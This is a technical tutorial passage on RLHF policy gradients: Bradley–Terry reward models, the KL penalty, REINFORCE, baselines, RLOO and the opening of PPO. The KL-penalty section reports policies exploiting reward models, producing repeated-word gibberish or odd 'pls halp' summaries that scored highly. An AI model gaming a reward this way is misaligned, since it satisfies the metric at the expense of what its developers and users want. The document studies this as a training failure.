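# Policy Gradients in RLHF: REINFORCE, PPO and the Offline Alternatives

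## Language models as policies, and the objective of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second network learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and training then adjusts the language model so that the answers it samples score higher. The classic algorithms for that last step, REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), use answers the model has just sampled. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a later method of the same name (DPO), which has the same objective but learns from a stored set of comparisons, without sampling during training.

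### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

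$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, so a language model is already a policy.

In RLHF, an action can be a single token or a whole answer. In the token framing, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. In the whole-answer framing, the prompt is the only state and the episode ends after one action, which reinforcement learning researchers call a bandit problem. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the whole-answer framing suits RLHF better, because only finished answers earn a true reward. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many implementations treat the whole answer as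 a single action. Others mix the two framings.

Treating the whole answer as one action and treating each token as an action give the same distribution over answers and the same expected reward. Treating tokens as actions lets an algorithm assign credit or blame to individual tokens, but it then needs some estimate of how well a half-finished answer will turn out. Both framings, as described here, also assume that the policy generates everything after the prompt, which is no longer true once a model calls tools or talks with a user over many turns.

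A toy case makes the rest easier to follow. Take one prompt and suppose that only three answers to it are possible. The policy gives them these probabilities, and a reward model gives them these scores:

| Answer | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |

The expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. The policy produces the best answer least often, so making that answer more likely would raise the expected reward.

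### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on text. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that showed the better behaviour. With 900 of these comparisons, a simulated robot learned in under an hour to do backflips, a task for which no reward function was available. The separate reward network saved human labour. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and people judged less than 1% of it in these experiments.

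Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make the model's story continuations more cheerful or more descriptive. Summarisation went less well. With 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked the result, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check.

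In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their labellers more closely and used larger models. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied the method to general requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

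The InstructGPT pipeline became the standard one:

1. Labellers write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them by ordinary next-token prediction. This is supervised fine-tuning, and Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for it. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves later as the reference policy.
2. Labellers compare sampled answers. In this case they ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and every ranking breaks down into 6 to 36 preference pairs. A reward model learns to predict the choices.
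3. The policy starts from the fine-tuned model and trains to score well on the reward model. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

The second step has to turn choices into numbers, and it does so with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

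$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. In the toy case, people would choose C over A with probability σ(1), about 0.73, and C over B with probability σ(2), about 0.88. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs. The loss is large on pairs where the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

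The formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons can't determine the reward's absolute level. Rewards of 101, 100 and 102 for A, B and C would predict the same choices as 1, 0 and 2. Adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the predictions either. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by shifting the rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

These scores rest on a simplified model and noisy data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a tractable approximation, not as a claim that human values really are a single number. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time. The formula also implies that people almost never choose wrongly when one answer is far better,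 but real people make mistakes at some steady rate. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten was random.

### The objective and its penalty

The third step maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of training prompts. The first term is the average score of the answers the policy samples. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over those same answers. It is zero when the policy matches the reference policy, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto answers the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. In practice, implementations often fold the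 penalty into the reward. They take each answer's log-ratio, which is the logarithm inside the KL average, subtract $\beta$ times that number from the answer's score, and train on this penalised reward. InstructGPT's final version had one more term, which rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text, because the models had otherwise got worse at some standard language tasks.

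Without the penalty, the best policy in the toy case is to always answer C, for an expected reward of 2. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, with any reward function, plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, or shares it among the answers that tie for top. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety.

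Suppose we add the penalty with $\beta = 1$ and take the probabilities in the table as the reference policy. Always answering C then gives a divergence of log(1/0.2), about 1.61, which reduces the objective to 0.39. The reference policy incurs no penalty and scores higher, at 0.9. The best policy lies between these two, with probabilities of roughly 0.43, 0.10 and 0.47 and an objective of 1.14. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for always answering C falls to 0.16, and a policy that nearly always answers C is close to the best available.

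The second problem, after collapse, is that the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores can be worthless outside that range. Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in an experiment where the reward was an automatic rating of how positive a text sounded. The policy continued three quite different story openings with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The rating model gave such text a 99.97% chance of being positive. They also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness, but the output was still gibberish. The policy therefore has to stay near text that the reward model can score reliably, as well as remain varied.

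A penalty that is too weak fails in a similar way. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers with different values of $\beta$ and had people rate their summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse while the predicted score kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Summaries from the most heavily optimised policy still conveyed the gist of a post, but they shared a bizarre style, with many triple question marks and closing pleas such as "pls halp".

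The case for the penalty is weaker than these examples suggest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) relays a finding that, at the same KL distance from the starting model, training with an explicit penalty gave a higher reward-model score than training without one and stopping early, but no more true reward. Lambert notes that many projects now drop the penalty when training on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, presumably because an answer checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But the penalty can still matter on such tasks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without the penalty, and that a $\beta$ as small as 0.0001 prevented this.

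### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

The online/offline distinction is different from the on-policy/off-policy distinction, though people often treat them as the same. Training is online if it draws and scores new samples as it goes, and offline if the dataset is complete before training starts. Data are on-policy if they come from the current version of the policy, and off-policy if they come from anything else, including the same model a few updates ago.

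- **Online and on-policy:** sample a batch of answers, score them, make one update and throw the batch away. The simplest form of REINFORCE does this.
- **Online and off-policy:** sample a batch and make several updates from it, as PPO does. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. Lambert gives a second route to the same place, in systems where separate machines generate answers and compute updates, so that the generating machines may hold older parameters.
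- **Offline and off-policy:** train on a fixed file of preference pairs, as in the basic form of DPO.

Offline data can be on-policy only for the first update, and only if the stored answers came from the model about to be trained. That update changes the model, so the data is off-policy afterward.

The older papers also use "online" and "offline" to describe when the *human labels* are collected. Ziegler and colleagues call a run offline if people judged only the original model's samples, but it is online in the sense used here because the policy then trained on fresh samples of its own. The timing of the labels matters because a reward model trained on early behaviour may misjudge later behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies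 that repeated the same sequence of events. For InstructGPT, most comparisons used outputs from the supervised models, and some used outputs from policies already in reinforcement learning.

### A reward with no slope

Neural networks learn by gradient steps, each of which computes how a small change in each parameter would change the objective, then moves the parameters in the direction that improves it. This is straightforward in supervised fine-tuning because the target text is given and its probability is a smooth function of the parameters.

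The reward in RLHF is computed on sampled text, so it can't be differentiated through the discrete tokens with respect to the policy's parameters. Suppose the policy samples answer C and the reward model returns 2. A small change in the parameters may raise the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.201, but if the policy still samples C, the score is still 2. If the change causes the policy to sample another answer, the score jumps to that answer's score.

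The expected reward does have a gradient with respect to $\theta$. In the toy case it is $1 \cdot \pi_\theta(A) + 0 \cdot \pi_\theta(B) + 2 \cdot \pi_\theta(C)$, which we can differentiate directly because the parameters enter only through the probabilities. With real text, the sum has too many terms to compute. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the story continuations in Ziegler et al. were 24 tokens long, which allows more than $10^{112}$ different answers to a single prompt. A training algorithm therefore has to estimate the gradient from a small sample of scored answers.

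## REINFORCE: estimating a gradient from sampled answers

REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the expected reward from a small number of sampled answers. It multiplies each answer's reward by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, which backpropagation can compute. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) set out the general method, and PPO and related methods still build on this product.

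### The log-derivative identity

For a single prompt, differentiating the expected reward answer by answer gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The sum has too many terms to compute, and in this form we can't estimate it by sampling either. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 3*, part of a course that accompanies his textbook, we can draw samples from $\pi_\theta$ but not from $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$, because the gradient isn't a probability distribution. Its entries sum to zero, and some of them are negative.

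The way out is the chain rule for logarithms. The derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Substituting the right-hand side into the sum puts a probability back in front of every term:

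$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The gradient is now an average over answers that the policy produces, so we can estimate it by sampling $N$ answers and averaging the bracketed quantity. The code doesn't weight answers by their probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, because likely answers already turn up more often in the batch. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all the batches we might have drawn is the true gradient.

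The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the score function, which has no connection with the scores a reward model gives. It is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled answer more likely. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum, and the score function is a sum too:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

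Supervised fine-tuning computes the same gradients when $y$ is the target text, so a REINFORCE step is like a fine-tuning step on the model's own answer, scaled by the reward. A reward of 2 makes the step twice as large as a reward of 1 would, and a negative reward makes the answer less likely.

### Why the environment drops out

The same derivation works when the policy doesn't write everything after the prompt. Let a trajectory $\tau$ start in state $s_0$, and let the policy take an action $a_0$, the environment move to a new state $s_1$, and so on. The probability of the whole trajectory factorises as

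$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0) \,\times\, \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\times\, \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p(s_0)$ is the probability of drawing this prompt, and $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the environment responds as it did. In ordinary RLHF the transitions are deterministic, since the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. But if the action is a search query, the next state includes the pages the search returns, and nobody can write down their probabilities.

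Applying the log-derivative identity to $p_\theta(\tau)$ gives $\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\tau[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)]$, where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. Taking logs turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\theta$, the language model's weights. Changing the weights changes which queries the model tends to send, but not which prompts are in the dataset or what the search engine returns for a given query. The first and last terms don't contain $\theta$ at all, so their gradients are zero, which leaves

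$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The environment still affects the gradient because its transition probabilities help determine the distribution of trajectories in the expectation. Because of the cancellation, we don't need to know these probabilities as long as we can sample from them by running the environment.

REINFORCE doesn't require the reward or the environment to be differentiable, or even known in advance, because the reward enters the formula only as a number. That number could come from a reward model or from a person pressing a button. In *ARCA* (2026), it comes from an external check on a finished answer, such as an exact match or the share of unit tests that the model's code passes.

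Treating the reward as a black box also discards information. *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017) notes that the REINFORCE estimator uses only the final outcome, not how the outcome depends on the action. After sampling answer C in the three-answer example, we know that C earns 2 but not whether a small edit would earn 3. When the reward is a differentiable function of a continuous output, other estimators can use the reward's slope to get much lower variance. Text is discrete, so these estimators don't apply to it directly.

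### Williams's rule and the policy gradient theorem

Williams wrote about networks of units that choose their outputs at random. After each trial, every unit receives the same reward $r$, and each weight $w_{ij}$ changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,(r - b_{ij})\,e_{ij}, \qquad e_{ij} = \frac{\partial \ln g_i}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

where $g_i$ is the probability of the output that unit $i$ produced. The name REINFORCE abbreviates "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility", and Lambert suspects that the word came before the phrase. The nonnegative factor $\alpha_{ij}$ is the learning rate. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline $b_{ij}$, and the characteristic eligibility $e_{ij}$ is the score function for that one weight.

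Williams proved that if all weights share a learning rate $\alpha$, the average update is $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward. With unequal learning rates, the average update never points against the gradient. Williams also covered networks with deterministic hidden units and random outputs, where backpropagation can compute the eligibilities. A language model fits this description because it computes token probabilities deterministically and only the sampling of tokens is random. For tasks with $k$ steps and one reward at the end, the rule becomes $\alpha(r - b)\sum_t e(t)$, which is also the formula for an answer of $k$ tokens.

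These results concern the average direction of a step, and Williams had no general proof that the algorithm converges to anything good. In the simplest case, with two possible actions and no baseline, the policy always ends up choosing one action with certainty, which can be the worse one. The average step is always towards the better action, but an unlucky run of samples can make that action so rare that the policy stops sampling it.

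In 1999, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put the gradient in a more general form, the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ there. The theorem has no term in $\nabla_\theta d^{\pi}(s)$, even though changing the policy also changes which states it visits. Such a term would be very hard to estimate.

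The proof starts from the value of a state, which is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. By the product rule, its gradient has one part for the change in the action probabilities at $s$ and another for the change in $Q^{\pi}$. The immediate reward and the transitions don't depend on $\theta$, so $Q^{\pi}$ changes only through the values of later states. Applying the product rule to those values, and so on for the states that follow, leaves a sum over states of action-probability terms, each weighted by how often the policy reaches that state. This sum already accounts for the effect of $\theta$ on which states the policy visits.

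REINFORCE follows from the theorem if we estimate $Q^{\pi}$ with the observed reward. Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with a learned value function and had received little attention.

### One step on three answers

In the three-answer example, the policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards were 1, 0 and 2. Suppose the policy's parameters are three logits, $z_A$, $z_B$ and $z_C$, which a softmax turns into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The score function for the logit of answer $k$ is then $1 - \pi(k)$ if the sample was $k$ and $-\pi(k)$ otherwise.

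With only three answers, we can compute the exact gradient. For each logit, it is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average of 0.9:

- A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05
- B: 0.3 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.27
- C: 0.2 × (2 − 0.9) = 0.22

One step with a learning rate of 1 adds these to the logits, which changes the probabilities to about 0.52, 0.23 and 0.25. The expected reward rises from 0.90 to 1.02.

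REINFORCE estimates the gradient from sampled answers. Suppose we draw one answer. Half the time it is A, and the estimate for C's logit is 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2, which pushes the best answer *down*. A draw of B gives an estimate of zero because B's reward is zero. Only a draw of C, which happens one time in five, moves C's logit in the right direction, and then the estimate is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, about seven times too large. The average is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.22, which is the true gradient for C's logit, but no single draw gives an estimate close to it.

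### Why old samples stop working

The expectation in the gradient formula is over answers sampled from the *current* policy. After an update, the answers in the last batch come from the previous policy, so averaging over them no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the updated policy.

The error can be large enough to reverse the gradient's sign. Suppose that training has moved the toy policy to 0.43, 0.10 and 0.47, and that we reuse a large batch sampled from the original policy. The expected reward is now 1.37, and the true gradient on C's logit is 0.47 × (2 − 1.37), or about 0.30, so the logit should keep rising. The average over the old batch is 0.5 × 1 × (−0.47) + 0.2 × 2 × 0.53, or about −0.02, which would lower it. C makes up only 20% of the old batch but now has a probability of 0.47, and the plain formula does not correct for the difference.

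If we kept taking steps on this one batch, the policy would settle at about 0.56 for A, zero for B and 0.44 for C. These are the original probabilities multiplied by the rewards and rescaled to sum to one. REINFORCE on a fixed batch turns into reward-weighted imitation of that batch, whereas the policy that maximises expected reward always answers C.

This is why the simplest form of REINFORCE uses each batch only once, which slows training because generating text is often the slowest part. In *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), synchronous training, where sampling and updating take turns, took about 105 hours to reach its best accuracy on a task with long contexts and tool use. Letting the samples lag by up to two updates, with extra measures to control variance, matched that accuracy in about 42 hours.

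Larger lags can destabilize training. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with samples up to ten updates old. They reweighted the samples to correct for the mismatch, which PPO also does in a different form, but a few samples came to dominate each update, and accuracy then dropped abruptly.

No large system is perfectly on-policy. Even when the sampling and training software use the same weights, they compute slightly different probabilities because their numerical precision and low-level code differ. Lambert concludes that recent results with language models all come from setups that don't quite meet the theory's assumptions. Most systems rely on nearly fresh data being good enough.

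### Subtracting a baseline

The single-draw estimates in the toy case were poor partly because the raw reward doesn't show whether an answer was better than usual. A's reward of 1 is barely above average, but the plain formula pushes A up firmly whenever it appears. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward fixes this, and it doesn't change the average gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

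The probabilities always sum to one, so the sum has no slope. Subtracting $b$ from every reward subtracts something whose average is zero.

The first step of the proof takes $b$ outside the sum, which is valid only if $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled answer. It may depend on the prompt. When each token counts as an action, $b$ may also depend on everything written before that token, because with the earlier text fixed, the term containing $b$ still averages to zero over the next token. If $b$ depended on the answer, the result could be useless. For example, $b = r(x,y)$ would make every update zero.

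The proof that a baseline leaves the mean unchanged also assumes fresh samples. On the stale batch from the toy case, subtracting a baseline of 0.9 changes the average for C's logit from −0.02 to 0.22. This change in the mean happens to help here.

With fresh samples and a baseline equal to the expected reward, the estimates for C's logit from a single draw are as follows:

| Sampled answer | Probability | No baseline | Baseline of 0.9 |
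|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.88 |
| **Mean** | | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| **Variance** | | 0.484 | 0.116 |

The variance is the average squared estimate minus the squared mean. Without a baseline it is (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 2.56) − 0.048 = 0.484, and with the baseline it is 0.116. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient would take about 1,000 samples without the baseline and about 240 with it. The baseline also makes a draw of B informative. B did worse than average, so the update lowers B and raises the other two.

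A baseline can reduce the variance by far more than this, because the overall level of a learned reward is arbitrary. If the three rewards were 101, 100 and 102, the exact gradient would be the same, but the variance for C's logit would be about 1,656 without a baseline and still 0.116 with a baseline of 100.9. Williams describes a case with two actions whose rewards are both positive. Without a baseline, every action becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it, even the worse one, so the policy follows a biased random walk that can end up favouring the worse action. If the baseline lies between the two rewards, every update favours the better action.

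Implementations that fold the KL penalty into the reward can treat the penalty as a fixed number attached to each sampled answer, even though it contains $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and so depends on $\theta$. The derivation treated the reward as fixed. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) shows that when the reward depends on $\theta$, the gradient gains an extra term, the average of the reward's own gradient. For the KL penalty, that term is $-\beta$ times the average score function, which is zero.

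The expected reward isn't quite the best baseline. To minimise the variance summed over all the parameters, the baseline should give more weight to answers with large score functions:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\, \|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big]}$$

In the toy case, the optimal baseline $b^*$ is about 0.94. Summed over the three logits, the variance is 0.850 with no baseline, 0.305 with a baseline of 0.9 and 0.304 with $b^*$, so using $b^*$ instead of 0.9 barely reduces the variance further. Similarly, Williams reported that the optimal baseline sped up learning only slightly in simulations by Peter Dayan.

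### Moving averages and leave-one-out

Nobody knows the expected reward for a real prompt, so we have to estimate it. Williams's suggestion was a moving average of past rewards, which puts more weight on recent ones:

$$b_t = \gamma\, r_{t-1} + (1 - \gamma)\, b_{t-1}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

Ahmadian and colleagues use an even simpler version in their REINFORCE experiments, the plain average of all rewards since the start of training. Both versions add almost no computation and keep the gradient unbiased because they use only earlier samples.

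A moving-average baseline has the weakness of using the same number for every prompt. Suppose answers to an easy prompt earn around 5, answers to a hard one earn around −3, and the moving average is 1. REINFORCE then pushes up the probability of every sampled answer to the easy prompt, including the bad ones, and pushes down the probability of every sampled answer to the hard prompt. These pushes cancel on average, but within a single batch they can obscure the differences between good and bad answers to the same prompt.

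REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids this by sampling $K$ answers to each prompt. The baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other $K - 1$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[\, r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r(x,y_j) \Big] \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used this baseline to train a model that proposes routes for the travelling salesman problem. They later credited the basic idea to a 2016 paper by Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende. Ahmadian and colleagues applied the baseline to RLHF. The samples are independent, so the other answers' rewards don't depend on $y_i$, and the baseline proof applies exactly.

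Suppose four draws from the toy policy give A, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 2. The baseline for each A is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1, so both A's get a weight of zero. B's baseline is 4/3 and C's is 2/3, so their weights are −4/3 and +4/3. The update moves probability from B to C and leaves A alone.

A baseline estimated from three rewards is noisy, but it still provides most of the variance reduction that the true expected reward would. For C's logit, averaging four samples without a baseline gives a variance of 0.121. The leave-one-out baseline reduces it to 0.040, and using the true expected reward as the baseline would reduce it to 0.029.

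Using the mean of all $K$ rewards as the baseline for every answer requires only one number instead of $K$, but it breaks the independence condition because each answer's own reward is part of its baseline. Each weight is then $(K-1)/K$ of its leave-one-out value, so with four samples the average update points in the right direction but is three-quarters of the right length. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this. The popular algorithm GRPO starts from this kind of group mean.

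RLOO needs several answers per prompt, so a fixed sampling budget covers fewer prompts. A prompt also contributes nothing to the gradient when all $K$ answers get the same reward, because every weight is then zero.

### Long answers, rare rewards and credit

The toy policy takes a single action with three options, but a real answer has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the noise in the gradient estimate grows with each one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, attribute this to the estimator multiplying one reward by the sum of all the tokens' score functions. Each token's score function averages to zero given the text before it, so the terms in the sum behave like the steps of a random walk. Their variances add, so the variance of the sum keeps growing as the answer gets longer.

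As a simplified example, suppose an answer consists of 1,000 fair coin flips, each with its own logit, and the reward is 1 if one particular flip lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The baseline is 0.5, so the reward minus the baseline is always +0.5 or −0.5, and so is the score function for each flip. The gradient estimate for a flip is the product of these two factors. For the flip that decides the reward, they always have the same sign, so every sample gives exactly 0.25, which is the true gradient. For each of the other 999 flips, the true gradient is zero, but every sample gives either +0.25 or −0.25 at random. We would need to average about 1,000 samples to reduce the overall size of this noise to that of the true gradient, and about twice as many for an answer twice as long.

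The example also shows the credit assignment problem. After one sample, REINFORCE can't distinguish the flip that earned the reward from the 999 that didn't, because it multiplies every flip's gradient by the same number. Likewise, if a model writes a correct proof with a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour as much as the key step, and a single arithmetic slip at the end of a proof leads the update to discourage all the sound reasoning before it. The algorithm can separate useful steps from useless ones only statistically, over many samples in which a step like the detour appears sometimes with success and sometimes without. Williams found the version of REINFORCE for multi-step tasks especially slow, and attributed this to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

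In many reinforcement learning problems, we can remove some of the noise by multiplying each action's score function by only the rewards that come after that action. This leaves the mean unchanged because an action can't affect earlier rewards. It helps very little in RLHF, because the reward model's score arrives after the last token and so still multiplies every token's score function. Only the KL penalty benefits, since implementations can apply it token by token.

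Rare rewards make the gradient estimate noisier. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With eight samples per prompt, about 92% of groups contain no correct answer, and RLOO's update for those groups is exactly zero. The whole gradient for this problem comes from the few groups with a correct answer, where the update strongly pushes up the probability of every token in one lucky answer.

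Some tokens add more noise than others. Li and colleagues measure a token's contribution by the squared length of its gradient with respect to the logits, which equals $1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. A token the model was almost sure of contributes almost nothing, while one of two equally likely tokens contributes 0.5. In the toy case, A contributes 0.38, B 0.78 and C 0.98, so rarer answers cause larger updates. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) makes the same point about language-model agents, where the gradients of rare actions amplify the noise in the final reward.

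For agents that act over many steps, the same action can lead to quite different final rewards depending on what happens later. That work argues that this variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A pass-or-fail reward limits the growth, since the variance of a number between 0 and 1 never exceeds 0.25. But even a bounded reward can become almost useless as evidence about one early action.

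High variance can end a training run even when all the samples come from the current policy. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning this way, using group-mean baselines. The model often improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient surged and its scores crashed. They then replaced the group mean with a baseline that varies from token to token and gives more weight to answers that have accumulated large gradients so far. Training stayed stable, and groups of four answers performed as well as groups of 32 had before, which cut the number of generated tokens by more than 65%. The optimal weighting made almost no difference with three answers, but it apparently matters considerably over thousands of tokens.

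A baseline that varies within the answer can also help with credit assignment. According to the lecture notes for Stanford's machine learning course CS229, a near-optimal baseline at any step is the expected reward from that point on. For a language model, this is the reward the answer is expected to earn, given the part already written. A rise or fall in this expectation after a token is direct evidence of whether that token helped. RLOO can't supply this expectation because it compares only finished answers, so PPO trains a second network to predict it.

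## PPO: lower variance and several updates from each batch

PPO adds a value model and a clipped importance ratio to REINFORCE. The value model lowers the variance of the gradient by giving each token its own baseline. The clipped ratio lets the trainer make several updates from one batch of answers and limits how far those updates move the policy. Each can be used without the other. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio but drops the value model, and researchers had paired value models with other update rules before PPO existed.

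### A value for every partial answer

The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the future reward that the policy earns from that state on average. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than that average:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

In the three-answer example, the prompt's value is 0.9, so the advantages are +0.1 for A, −0.9 for B and +1.1 for C. When whole answers are the actions, subtracting this value is the same as using the expected-reward baseline. It improves on that baseline when each token is an action, because every partial answer then has its own value. That value depends only on the text before the token, so subtracting it leaves the mean gradient unchanged.

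Nobody can compute these values for a real policy, so PPO trains a value model (also called a critic) to predict them. Suppose the policy writes a four-token answer that earns a reward of 2. The value model predicts 0.9 from the prompt alone, then 1.0, 0.4 and 1.6 after the first three tokens. By these predictions, the second token was a mistake and the third a recovery. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures each change:

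$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

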